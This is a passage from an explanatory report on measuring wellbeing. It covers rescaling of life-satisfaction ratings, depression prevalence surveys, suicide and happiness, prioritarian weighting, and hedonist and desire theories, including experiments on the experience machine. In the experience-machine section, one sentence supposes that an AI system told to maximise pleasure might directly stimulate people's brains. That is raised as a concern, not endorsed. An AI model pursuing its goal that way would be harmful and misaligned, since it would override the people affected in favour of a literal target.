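| 1984–88 | 6.50 | 5.86 | 10.15 | 11.68 |
| 2004–08 | 7.11 | 6.57 | 12.68 | 17.21 |

Corrected satisfaction nearly doubled with a shift and rose to 2.6 times its starting level with a stretch. Over the same period, GDP per person rose to about 2.7 times its starting level, and an index combining income, life expectancy, schooling and democracy rose by 50%. Reported ratings rose by only half a point, and even that rise may come from combining three sets of surveys, since none of them shows a clear trend on its own.

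The corrected figures are hard to believe if taken literally. Both final averages are well above 10, which in 1959 stood for the best possible life. The shift-only version places the worst possible life of 2004–08 at 5.6 on the 1959 scale, only a point below the average American life that year. Prati and Senik call the assumptions behind both the reported and the corrected series implausibly extreme, and expect the truth to lie between the two. They conclude that Americans' wellbeing probably rose, but they don't claim that it doubled.

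### How much depends on memory

The corrected rise comes almost entirely from the gap between current and recalled ratings, which averages about 0.8 points per five-year step. If the memory error is larger than 0.12, the rise shrinks. With only a shift, each extra 0.1 points of error removes 0.9 points from the total gain of 6.1. An error of 0.6, the largest that Prati and Senik try, would leave a gain of about 1.8 points, and an error of 0.8 would leave none.

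The 1998 poll also has an unusually large influence. The paper's table gives a current average of 7.10 and a recalled average of 5.70, but lists the gap as 0.40 instead of 1.40. If 0.40 is the correct gap, the shift-only gain falls by a point, though most of it remains.

The result therefore holds only if people misjudge their position five years ago by no more, on average, than their position two weeks ago. Prati and Senik assume that recall becomes less precise with time but no more biased. To test this, they asked 557 people in the United Kingdom to recall their monthly income from one year and two years earlier, and found that the average error was about the same for both. Income is a doubtful guide to how people remember satisfaction, since people can often work out what they earned from the job they had. The test also compared only one year with two, which is weak evidence about the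 difference between two weeks and five years.

Prati and Senik's own earlier findings are a further reason for doubt. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022) used surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries and found that people tend to understate their past happiness. Happy people overstated how much their lives had improved, while unhappy people overstated how much theirs had got worse. According to Medical Xpress (2022), the 4,000 American participants remembered being less happy five years earlier than they had reported at the time. Prati and Senik attributed the gap to faulty memory in that paper, but in 2026 they attribute most of the same kind of gap to a change of scale. If the error depends on how people feel now, a constant 0.12 is wrong, and memory alone could produce an apparent rise in a contented country and an apparent fall in a miserable one.

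Ukraine's unchanged scores may hide a decline in happiness. Average ratings there were 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, after the Russian invasion, but in 2023 people recalled their position five years earlier as 6.56. Prati and Senik's correction lowers the 2023 figure to 3.3 or 2.7. However, the recalled rating could also be high because unhappy people exaggerate how much their lives have worsened.

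The French data are harder to explain by mood. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, French people gave an average rating of 6.72, the highest between 2016 and 2023. According to the 2022 finding, they should have remembered a clear improvement. But they also rated 2019 at 6.72, although in each of the four years before 2020 they had rated the previous year 0.1 to 0.2 points below the present. Rescaling explains this if lockdowns lowered people's idea of the best possible life. Easterlin's account of recall also explains it. In his account, people remember their past circumstances and judge them by today's standards, so someone confined at home would rate the freedom of 2019 highly.

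Prati and Senik also test whether corrected ratings follow events in people's lives more closely. In the German panel, events such as marriage and job loss explain 1.1% of the variation in yearly changes in reported satisfaction, and 1.5% to 2.2% of the variation in corrected changes. In a British online panel, the figures are 2.8% and 10% to 11%. This is weaker support for the correction than it looks, because the two measures also differ in how much noise they contain. If the scale has only shifted, the corrected change over a year is the current rating minus the rating recalled in the same interview, less 0.12. The reported change compares ratings from two interviews a year apart, so it includes differences in people's mood between the two days. Removing that noise would improve the fit even if nobody had rescaled.

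Corrected changes also better predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year. This is more persuasive because people could not yet know what would happen. But the effect of having a child depends on the memory correction. Reported satisfaction falls by 0.15 points in the year of a birth, but rises by 0.20 when corrected for a stretch with a memory error of 0.12. With an error of 0.24, the rise is no longer statistically significant, and with an error of 0.6 it becomes a fall of 0.25.

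Survey answers give more direct evidence that scales change. In Prati and Senik's survey of 1,627 Americans, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years before, and 20% said it was lower. Only 30% reported no change at either end of the scale. These answers make some rescaling plausible, but do not show how much occurred between 1959 and 2008.

### National scores that do change

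Prati and Senik write that if reported satisfaction is the right measure, governments have little hope of achieving a lasting rise in national happiness. O'Connor replies that lasting changes do occur, as long-run rises in most countries show. In 1974, Easterlin had already observed a sustained rise followed by a decline in the only time series then available. If people adjusted completely to every change, either in their feelings or in their use of the scale, such trends would not appear.

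That is good evidence against complete adjustment, but partial rescaling remains possible and could also distort comparisons between countries. If standards rise fastest where the economy grows fastest, rescaling would hide the most improvement in the countries with the most growth, flattening the relation between growth and reported satisfaction even if growth did make people feel better. Checking this would require recalled ratings from many countries over many years, but the Gallup World Poll dropped its question about the past in 2009 and brought it back only in 2023.

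### What this means for maximising welfare

Adaptation lowers the value of material comfort. Suppose a higher income adds 0.2 points of satisfaction in the first year. If the gain lasts for 40 years, each person receives 0.2 × 40, or 8 WELLBYs. If it falls to 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05 in the next three years and then disappears, each person receives 0.5. A planner who counted only the first year would value both cases equally, and would undervalue preventing unemployment or disability, to which people adapt less. People may also adapt to bad conditions and be satisfied with very little, which some philosophers regard as an objection to relying on satisfaction at all.

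When people compare incomes, one person's gain is partly another's loss, so a planner can't calculate the benefit of making everyone richer by adding up what each household would gain if it alone became richer. If doubling one household's income adds 0.3 points to its happiness score and 0.2 of that comes from overtaking others, doubling every household's income adds only 0.1 points to each score. Card's experiment also suggests that keeping pay secret can raise satisfaction without raising anyone's pay.

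When people rescale their answers, the same reported score can stand for a different level of satisfaction. In the invented example, average satisfaction is 0.6 points higher under policy C than under policy A. At the shift-only rate for the United States, about 0.12 points a year, five years of rescaling under A and none under C would produce that gap even if people felt equally satisfied. A planner who maximised reported scores would therefore have a reason to keep people's idea of the best possible life modest. In Germany, reported satisfaction in 2020 was 7.69, the highest from 2017 to 2020, yet in 2022 people recalled 2020 as clearly the worst of those four years, at 6.58. Because the correction counts a low recalled rating as progress, a planner who maximised the corrected score could raise it by persuading people that their lives used to be worse than they were.

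## Depression as a goal separate from average happiness

In the invented example, average life satisfaction is higher under Policy A than under D (7.0 against 6.8), but 8% of people have depression in any year under A, against 3% under D. A planner who looked only at the average would choose A. Whether the difference in depression should change that choice depends partly on how well surveys measure depression and partly on whether misery should count for more than it does in an average.

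### How surveys count depression

The World Health Organization runs the World Mental Health Surveys, which use the same structured interview in every country. *Cross-national epidemiology of DSM-IV major depressive episode* (Bromet et al., 2011) reports the results for 89,037 adults in 18 countries. The interviewer first asks whether the person has had a period of several days or longer when they felt sad, felt discouraged or lost interest in things. Anyone who says yes to at least one gets the full set of questions about depression.

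A person has had a major depressive episode if they had at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks or more, and at least one of the five was depressed mood or loss of interest. The other seven symptoms are changes in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, restlessness or slowness, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and recurrent thoughts of death. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment.

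The same interview gives several rates. The lifetime rate is the share of people who have ever had an episode, and the 12-month and 30-day rates are the shares who had one in the 12 months or 30 days before it. A 50-year-old whose only episode was three months of depression at 22 counts only towards the lifetime rate.

A symptom score, unlike a diagnosis, just adds up recent symptoms. On the PHQ-9 questionnaire, a person who has had poor sleep, tiredness, poor appetite and trouble concentrating nearly every day for two weeks scores 12. That is above the usual cut-off of 10, even though the person has neither low mood nor loss of interest and so does not meet the criteria for depression.

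### Are richer countries more depressed?

The answer in the World Mental Health Surveys depends on the period.

| Share of adults | Ten high-income countries | Eight low- to middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes to a screening question | 52.3% | 54.1% |
| Depressive episode, lifetime | 14.6% | 11.1% |
| Depressive episode, past 12 months | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Depressive episode, past 30 days | 1.8% | 2.6% |

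Richer countries look more depressed than poorer ones by lifetime rates, but less depressed by 30-day rates. The 12-month rates do not differ significantly between the two groups. They vary much more within each group, from 2.2% in Japan to 8.3% in the United States among richer countries, and from 3.8% in China to 10.4% in Brazil among poorer ones.

Faulty memory could explain why the lifetime and 12-month figures disagree. The 12-month rate is about 38% of the lifetime rate in the richer countries and 53% in the poorer ones. If the ratio were also 38% in the poorer countries, their 12-month rate would imply a lifetime rate of about 15.6%, higher than the richer countries' 14.6%. Depression may last longer or recur more often in poorer countries, but Bromet and colleagues think it simpler to suppose that people there forget more of their past episodes. Poorer countries also tend to have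 younger populations, so their people have had fewer years in which to become depressed.

*Intimate partner violence and depression among women in rural Ethiopia* cites an extreme case, an earlier survey in Butajira that found a lifetime rate of depression of 4.5% among women and a one-month rate of 3.8%. If both figures were right, more than four-fifths of the women who had ever been depressed were depressed in the month of the interview. It seems more likely that many women did not recall or report earlier episodes.

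Stigma is harder to correct for because it can lower every rate at once. The surveys also covered Nigeria, where the lifetime rate of depression was only 3.1% and the 12-month rate 1.1%. Bromet and colleagues left Nigeria out of their comparison because they doubted that people there had been willing to describe their symptoms to strangers. They may well have been right to do so, but including Nigeria would have lowered the poorer group's 12-month rate, perhaps to below the richer group's.

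Bilingual clinicians in each country reviewed and adapted the key phrases to limit translation errors. But the diagnostic criteria were the same everywhere, so the interview could miss people whose depression takes a form that the criteria don't describe. Bromet and colleagues also checked whether the interview was stricter in some countries than in others. A stricter interview would identify only the most severe cases, so countries with low rates should have had the most impaired patients. Instead, countries with higher rates tended to have more impaired patients (correlation 0.48).

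That makes a difference in strictness less likely, but it doesn't rule out reticence. People reluctant to admit sadness may also be reluctant to admit they can't cope with daily tasks, which would lower both figures. Japan had the lowest 12-month rate and also reported exceptionally little impairment.

The Brazilian, Chinese and Indian surveys each covered a single city or area, and none of the surveys reached people in hospitals or prisons. They also missed people who had already died, and life expectancy was 10 to 15 years shorter in developing countries. This evidence is too weak to conclude with confidence that depression is more common in richer countries. Even if it were, that would not show that income makes people depressed, because within France, Germany, New Zealand and the United States, the poorest people had about twice the odds of recent depression as the richest.

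### The newest estimates

The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) combines surveys from around the world in a statistical model. Its latest results are in *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026). The collaborators mostly rely on surveys that ask about the past 12 months or less, because people forget older episodes. If a survey used a symptom scale or a different definition, they adjust its result by comparing similar populations measured both ways.

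An estimated 236 million people had major depression in 2023, up from 102 million in 1990. Much of this 131% increase reflects a larger and older world population. After adjusting for age, the rate rose by 41% (uncertainty range 10% to 86%), from about 2.0% to 2.8%. About two-thirds of the rise in the rate came after 2019, mostly in the first year of the pandemic. The model behind these estimates uses each country's COVID-19 death rate to help predict depression, so for countries without recent surveys, the jump is probably largely an assumption.

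Another 89 million people had dysthymia, a milder but long-lasting form of depression. WHO's *World mental health today* (2025) gives a similar total of 332 million people with depression in 2021, but its prevalence figures come from the previous edition of the same study, so the two totals are not independent.

These estimates give little support to the idea that depression is mainly a problem of rich countries. *Over Three Decades of Mental Health in Sub‐Saharan Africa* cites the 2023 edition's rate of 4.4% for all depressive disorders in that region, compared with about 3.8% worldwide. However, surveys are scarce in many poor countries, and the model fills gaps partly with data from elsewhere in the region, so the African rate is not reliable to a tenth of a percentage point.

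The study also estimates burden, which takes severity into account, by multiplying the number of cases by a disability weight between 0 (no health loss) and 1 (equivalent to death). To set the weights, the researchers asked members of the public to compare short descriptions of two states of health and choose the healthier. Major depression accounted for the loss of 47.5 million healthy years in 2023. There were 236 million cases, so a year of major depression counts as the loss of about a fifth of a healthy year on average. This figure excludes deaths by suicide, which the study counts as a separate cause.

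WHO reports that only 9% of people with major depression receive minimally adequate treatment. If treatment helped many of the others, governments could reduce depression considerably before they had to give up much income or life expectancy.

### Suicide in happy places

In *Dark Contrasts*, Daly, Oswald and colleagues (2011) compared average life satisfaction with suicide rates and argued that the happiest places tend to have the highest suicide rates. Utah had the highest life satisfaction of any American state and the ninth-highest suicide rate, while New York ranked 45th for satisfaction and had the lowest suicide rate. The researchers suggested that unhappiness is harder to bear among contented neighbours, just as a low income may be harder to bear among rich ones. They did not claim that happy people are more likely to kill themselves.

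The correlations are weak. Across 21 Western countries, and across 15 European ones after adjusting for differences in population, the relationship is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Across the American states, after similar adjustments, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. Daly and colleagues describe it as significant, but with 51 observations (the states and the District of Columbia) it just misses the 5% level in a standard two-sided test. The adjusted suicide risks also come from people surveyed between 1978 and 2001, whereas the life satisfaction question dates from 2005. Daly and colleagues mention that John Helliwell studied a much larger set of countries and found the opposite pattern, with fewer suicides in happier countries. They suspect that cultural differences in suicide and its reporting explain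 part of his result.

*Suicide in Happy Places* (Pendergast, Wadsworth and Kubrin, 2019) repeated the American test with 1,563 counties, which are closer than states to the communities in which people compare themselves with others. It found no significant relationship between happiness and suicide, with or without controls for income, marriage, region, health and access to guns. Region may explain much of the earlier result. The Northeast has fewer suicides than the rest of the country, and it includes New York and New Jersey, two of the examples in *Dark Contrasts*.

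Pendergast and colleagues also tested the contrast explanation. They expected more suicides in counties where satisfaction was more unequal, but found this in only one of six age groups, people aged 45 to 54, which could easily be chance. The test is also poor because they measured inequality by adding up every respondent's squared distance from the county average without dividing by the number of respondents, so a county with more respondents scores higher even if its people are no more unequal. Contrast with happier neighbours could still matter, but neither study shows that it does.

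Suicide is an imperfect guide to depression. Pendergast and colleagues found more suicides where guns were more available, which could happen without any difference in depression. In the county results, average satisfaction predicts suicide poorly, so a planner should not expect a policy that raises satisfaction to lower suicide.

### How the average and the depression rate can rise together

Average happiness and depression can increase at the same time. In a hypothetical group of ten people, those who rate their lives 2 out of 10 are depressed and the others are not. A new policy that makes eight people better off and one much worse off could raise the average rating while causing one more person to become depressed.

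| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's rating | 2 | 2 |
| Ben's rating | 6 | 2 |
| Each of the other eight | 6 | 8 |
| Average rating | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| People with depression | 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 |

The eight gain 16 points in total and Ben loses 4, so the average rises by 1.2 points even though depression has doubled. Real growth could have a similar effect if it raised most incomes but put some people out of work, or if extra money helped the unhappiest people least, as in the American data on income and feelings.

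Average happiness is also not very sensitive to depression, because most people do not have it. Suppose everyone with depression under A and D rates their life 4. People without depression must then average 7.26 under A and 6.89 under D. If A's depression rate fell to D's 3%, its average would rise only from 7.0 to about 7.16. The suffering of those extra 50 people in every 1,000 does count towards the average, but small gains to the other 950 can offset it.

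### Should misery count for more?

Many philosophers think that helping people matters more the worse off they are. Derek Parfit called this the priority view, and it is now often known as prioritarianism. In its usual form, a planner converts each person's welfare, w, into a value, g(w), and adds up the values. The function g always rises with welfare, but less steeply at higher levels. Raising one person's welfare from 2 to 3 therefore adds more value than raising another's from 8 to 9.

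In a simple version, every point below 5 counts k times as much as a point above 5. Ben's fall from 6 to 2 then counts as 1 + 3k, and the others' gains still count as 16. The policy is an improvement if k is less than 5 and makes things worse if k is more than 5. If depressed people rate their lives 4 and everyone else is above 5, the planner also happens to prefer A to D when k is less than 5 and D to A when k is more than 5.

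One argument for giving extra weight to people who are worse off is that Ben gets nothing from the eight winners' gains. Someone can reasonably accept a painful year for better years later because they get the benefit themselves. Unlike a demand for equality, this priority gives no reason to make the happy eight worse off if that helps nobody. It also differs from a fixed minimum standard because a large enough gain to better-off people can still outweigh a loss to someone at the bottom.

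In its strict form, negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so the best policy is the one that leaves the least of it. Weaker forms also count happiness but give more weight to suffering. Karl Popper defended the underlying idea in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), arguing that a suffering person makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway.

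R. N. Smart replied in 1958 that a ruler who could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would then have a duty to do it, since this would prevent all future suffering. A negative utilitarian can answer that killing violates people's rights or takes from them a life they want to continue. But either answer abandons the strict view, because it gives weight to something besides suffering. Weaker forms of the view can avoid Smart's conclusion if the good in people's lives outweighs the suffering at the chosen weight.

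Another objection to priority is that survey data can't show whether k should be 2, 5 or 20, so the planner has to defend the number as a moral judgement. But counting every point equally is also a moral judgement, and it needs a defence as much as any other value of k.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve (2009) raised a problem about choices that affect only one person. Suppose a patient can choose between a treatment that leaves her at 8 or 2, with equal chances, and one that leaves her at 4.8 for certain. If she wants the highest expected welfare, she will choose the risky treatment, which averages 5. A planner with k set at 5 values the outcome of 2 at −10, so the risky treatment averages −1 and the safe one is worth 4. The planner would overrule her for her own sake, although the choice affects nobody else. Someone who supports priority could apply it only to conflicts between people,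 but would then have to explain why the same loss matters more when a different person bears it.

Depressed people and the worst-off people are also not the same group. The 12-month rate counts a short episode in an otherwise excellent life the same as a year of severe illness. It leaves out people who are hungry, bereaved or in constant pain but do not meet the criteria for depression. GBD's disability weights distinguish mild from severe depression, but they are meant to compare health, and the survey participants were not asked whose life was going worse. If the complaint is that life satisfaction scores understate how bad depression is, the planner should correct the scores before giving misery extra weight. Otherwise the extra weight would be compensating for a measurement error of unknown size.

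### Rates and total years of depression

A planner who decides to reduce depression must still choose between reducing the rate and reducing the total number of cases. *Comparative Trends in the Burden of Depressive Disorders in China and Globally* reports that the age-standardised rate in China fell between 1990 and 2021 while the number of cases rose. A health ministry needs the number of cases to plan for patients, but the rate is a better guide to how likely people of a given age are to be depressed.

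Length of life has a similar effect in the invented example. If the depression rate is the same at every age, the average number of years a person has depression is that rate multiplied by life expectancy.

| Policy (invented) | Life expectancy | Depression rate | Depressed years per life | Other years per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 8% | 6.4 | 73.6 |
| B | 88 | 6% | 5.28 | 82.72 |
| C | 72 | 7% | 5.04 | 66.96 |
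| D | 80 | 3% | 2.4 | 77.6 |

Each of these years includes some depression, but most episodes don't last all year. In the richer countries that Bromet and colleagues studied, the 30-day rate of depression was about a third of the 12-month rate. At that ratio, A's 6.4 depressed years would include about two years of depression.

D has the lowest rate of depression and the fewest depressed years. People under C are more likely than people under B to be depressed in any given year, but they have fewer depressed years because they die 16 years earlier. A planner told to minimise depressed years would prefer C to B for that reason alone. By this measure, reducing B's life expectancy from 88 to 84 would make it equal to C, and reducing it to 39 would make it better than D, with 2.34 depressed years. The same calculation would appeal to a strict negative utilitarian, who cares only about the total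 amount of suffering, if they measured suffering by depressed years.

Maximising the years without depression removes this incentive, but it makes B the best policy, even though D has less than half as many depressed years. Each person would have 5.12 more years without depression under B than under D, but also 2.88 more depressed years. The planner would ignore those extra depressed years and treat every year without depression as equally good, however unhappy the person was.

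Targeting the depression rate gives a planner no reason to shorten everyone's lives equally, but it can reward letting depressed people die. If 60 people in 1,000 have depression and 10 of them die, the rate falls from 6% to about 5.1% without anyone recovering. A planner with this target would also need to track deaths among people with depression.

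## Which conception of welfare should count

Income, long life, satisfaction and freedom from depression may each be good for a person in themselves, or only because they lead to something else that is. Income is the easiest to classify. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) treats wealth as valuable only as a means, and few philosophers would dispute this, though they disagree about what it is a means to.

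In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) sorted theories of welfare into three kinds that philosophers still use. Hedonists think pleasure makes a life good, desire theorists think getting what one wants does, and objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Many social scientists work with a fourth idea, that a life goes well if the person living it is satisfied with it. All four concern what is good for one person, and none settles how to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

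### Hedonism

Hedonists hold that a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in their life. Pleasure here means any experience that feels good, including quiet ones such as relief or interest. In their view, health and friendship benefit people only by adding pleasure or preventing pain. Hedonists therefore favour surveys and diaries that record how people feel, rather than questions about life as a whole.

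Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, valued a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration. If the time-use diary's scale from −3 to +3 had equal steps and a true zero, an hour at +3 would be worth three hours at +1, and an hour at −2 would cancel out two hours at +1.

The main argument for hedonism is that it's hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. Parfit describes how hedonists test other supposed goods by asking whether knowledge, or the awareness of beauty, would be good for someone who did not enjoy it and had no wish for it to continue. If the answer is no, they conclude that only the enjoyment was valuable. Parfit replies that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. A rectangle with no height has no area, but that doesn't make area the same thing as height. Enjoying knowledge may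 be very good for a person even if knowledge without enjoyment is worthless and so is enjoyment of something worthless.

Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. Parfit doubts that quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy share any distinctive feeling. He suggests that their common feature is that people want them while having them. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. He would have scored low on an affect survey, but Parfit's suggestion implies that his state of mind was better than confused euphoria would have been.

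Another dispute is whether some pleasures are worth more than others that feel just as good. The historian Thomas Carlyle called hedonism a philosophy for swine, because it ranks the pleasures of eating and of art on one scale. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are better in quality, and that people who have experienced both kinds should judge which are better. The usual objection, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is that if reading Shakespeare is better because it is noble, and not because it is more pleasant, then something other than pleasantness makes a life go well. To measure welfare as Mill understood it, a survey would have to record what people were enjoying as well as how good they felt.

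### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or being loved, while they floated in a tank. Once inside, they would believe it was all real. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. If hedonism is true, a life with more pleasure is better for the person, whether or not the experiences are real.
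2. A life in the machine would contain more pleasure than an ordinary life.
3. So if hedonism is true, entering the machine would be better for the person.
4. Entering the machine would not be better for the person.
5. So hedonism is false.

Most of the debate is about step 4. Its defenders point out that most people say they would refuse, even when told to ignore their duties to others, and argue that the best explanation is that people value reality for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes that this argument can't be a proof, because people might value something that isn't good for them. The argument also fails if something else explains the refusals better.

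Felipe de Brigard proposed such an explanation in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He told students that they had been living in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay, as did 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire in Monaco. In a third version, covered by The Chronicle of Higher Education, life outside was not described and 54% chose reality. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to give up the life they know, whether it is real or not, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people may also refuse because they dislike risk.

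Each version had only 24 participants, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about a third and three-quarters. Richard Rowland points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) that the machine is the familiar life in De Brigard's versions, so status quo bias now favours staying in it. He also notes that far more people left the machine for Monaco than for prison, as one would expect if they valued both pleasure and reality.

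Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias from both sides. He asked first-year students about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. About 55% of the students said the machine would be best for Boris, while only 16% of those who read Nozick's version said they would enter the machine themselves.

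That is a difference of about 40 percentage points, but status quo bias may account for only part of it. In slides for a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and only 12 to dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality.

Some people also refused for reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as the risk that the machine would break down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 34% of those who refused in Weijers's test of Nozick's version did this. Excluding their answers, roughly 44 of the remaining 57 participants (77%) still refused.

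Weijers concludes that his fairer version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. That seems right, though the result is hardly a success for hedonists. If hedonism is true, the machine is clearly better for Boris, yet 45% of the students chose reality for him. The students who chose the machine need not be hedonists, since they may think that reality matters but that so much extra pleasure matters more.

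Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people to choose one for Boris; 73 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake not to have let people answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) discusses a better objection. If both lives are equally happy, a person loses no happiness by choosing the real one, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, just in case. Rowland's result suggests that most people give reality some weight, but that weight could be tiny.

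Weijers's later experiment suggests that much of people's preference for reality comes from wanting to be with other people. Of 140 Americans, 42% thought they should accept a place in a machine. In another group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% thought so. This doesn't help hedonists much, because the machine offered enjoyable contact with imitations of those people. Anyone who refuses the imitations because they aren't the real people cares about something besides how life feels. However, some participants may have felt that it would be wrong to leave their families, even though Weijers had told them to consider only what was best for themselves.

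The experiments make the experience machine a much weaker objection to hedonism than textbooks suggest, but they don't eliminate it. The question also matters in practice, because an AI system told to maximise pleasure might stimulate people's brains directly if that produced more pleasure than improving their lives.

### Desire theories

Desire theorists hold that a life goes better the more the person's desires are fulfilled. A desire to write a novel is fulfilled only if the novel exists, so the machine would leave it unfulfilled. The same reasoning explains how deception can harm people who never discover it. If a man strongly wants his wife to be faithful, her affair is bad for him even if he never finds out.

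The theory also lets people decide for themselves what matters in their lives. This appealed to economists, who could observe choices but not pleasure. If someone pays $50 for a concert ticket, they presumably want to hear the concert at least as much as anything else they could have bought with the money. Desire theorists therefore favour measures such as choices, willingness to pay and real income. Income is useful because it helps people get many of the things they might want.

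Some desires have too little to do with a person's own life for their fulfilment to improve it. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The two never meet again, and the stranger is later cured. If every fulfilled desire counts towards welfare, the cure makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible.

The obvious remedy is to count only desires about one's own life, but it is hard to tell which desires those are. Parfit imagines an exile who will never hear from his children again. If an avalanche kills one of them, Parfit thinks this doesn't make the exile's own life worse, however much he wanted the child to live. But if the children's lives go badly because of how he raised them, even after his death, then on Parfit's account his own life is worse, because he has failed at something he wanted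 to achieve.

Counting desires one by one causes problems as well. Parfit describes a drug that gives no pleasure but makes people wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which is always available for free. Suppose each fulfilled desire counts as +10 and the wish never to have become an addict counts as −100. After a year, the addict's total is 3,650 − 100 = +3,550, so becoming addicted appears to be a great benefit. Desire theorists can't simply ignore desires that people would rather not have, because someone in severe pain would rather not have the desire for it to stop, and the pain is clearly bad for them.

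Parfit prefers to count only global desires, which concern a whole life or a large part of it. The addict would prefer a life without the drug, and that preference already takes the morning cravings into account. This gives a planner a reason not to treat all spending alike. A company that creates a craving and then sells the means to satisfy it raises income and the number of fulfilled desires, but may leave its customers with lives they would not have chosen.

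People can also want things because they know too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan raised in a monastery. He is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what either life would be like. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. That makes welfare harder to measure, because actual choices no longer reveal it.

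Even informed people could want strange things. John Rawls imagined a man who spends his life counting blades of grass, and in Parfit's version he knows that he could do important mathematics instead. Parfit adds someone who would most like to cause others as much pain as possible without being caught. Some desire theorists accept that these lives could be best for the people who want them. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, disagreed and required desires to be in harmony with reason. But if some things are worth wanting and others are not, their value seems to make them good for people, rather than the desire for them. Aristotle similarly held that people want things because they think them good.

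### Choosing the less happy option

The choice between hedonism and desire theories would matter less if people always chose what made them happiest. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones (2012) tested whether people even choose what they think will make them happiest. They described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allowed about 7.5 hours' sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours that allowed about 6.

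People's choices matched their predictions of happiness about 83% of the time on average. The mismatches were partly systematic, since people's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped to predict their choices even after the researchers accounted for predicted happiness.

This doesn't refute hedonism by itself, because hedonism is a claim about what is good for people, not what they pursue. People who choose the better-paid job may be making a mistake. They may also be giving up some of their own happiness for their family, which a hedonist can admire but would still call a sacrifice. And someone who says a job would make them "less happy" may be thinking of the first few months, while hedonism is concerned with happiness over a lifetime. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may choose differently when they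 have to live on six hours' sleep.

The results count against the claim that people seek only their own happiness. They also make it risky to use choices as a measure of happiness, or happiness as a measure of what people want. If many people would take the $140,000 job while expecting to be less happy in it, a planner who makes them happier may be giving them happiness they would have traded away.

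### Life-satisfaction theories

On a life-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they judge it to be going well by their own standards. The natural measure is to ask people how satisfied they are with their life, from 0 to 10. This is very attractive because people weigh the parts of their lives themselves. Someone who cares more about family than money can give family more weight when answering, so the planner doesn't need to set an exchange rate between them.

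Like Parfit's global desire theory, the theory relies on a person's view of their life as a whole, so it shares the problem of ignorance. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who is delighted with his life because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner answers that only informed and autonomous satisfaction shows how well a life is going. The businessman's satisfaction doesn't count if he would withdraw it on learning the truth. But surveys don't show whose satisfaction is informed, so even a theorist like Sumner could use the scores only as a rough guide.

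Daniel Haybron, a philosopher who studies happiness, doubts that satisfaction tracks welfare closely, even among people who know the facts, because people can reasonably judge the same life in more than one way. Someone who has survived a dangerous illness but now spends most days in pain might be grateful to be alive and rate their life 9. Another survivor with the same symptoms and values might dwell on what they have lost and answer 5. Neither has made a mistake, but it would be odd to conclude that one of their lives is going almost twice as well.

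A baby or someone with advanced dementia can suffer without having any view of how their life is going, so a life-satisfaction theorist needs a separate account of what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions philosophers who accept different theories for children and adults, but a planner would then have to compare welfare across the two theories.

Life-satisfaction theorists also have a reason to reject Prati and Senik's upward correction for rescaling, though hedonists can welcome it. On their view, welfare depends on how a life compares with the person's own standards, so a rating that falls because those standards have risen needs no correction.

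### People who are satisfied with very little

Poverty and oppression can lower what people hope for. Philosophers call the resulting wishes adaptive preferences. The standard example, from Jon Elster, is the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The objection to desire and life-satisfaction theories is that a person can get what they want, and be satisfied, only because they have learned to expect little.

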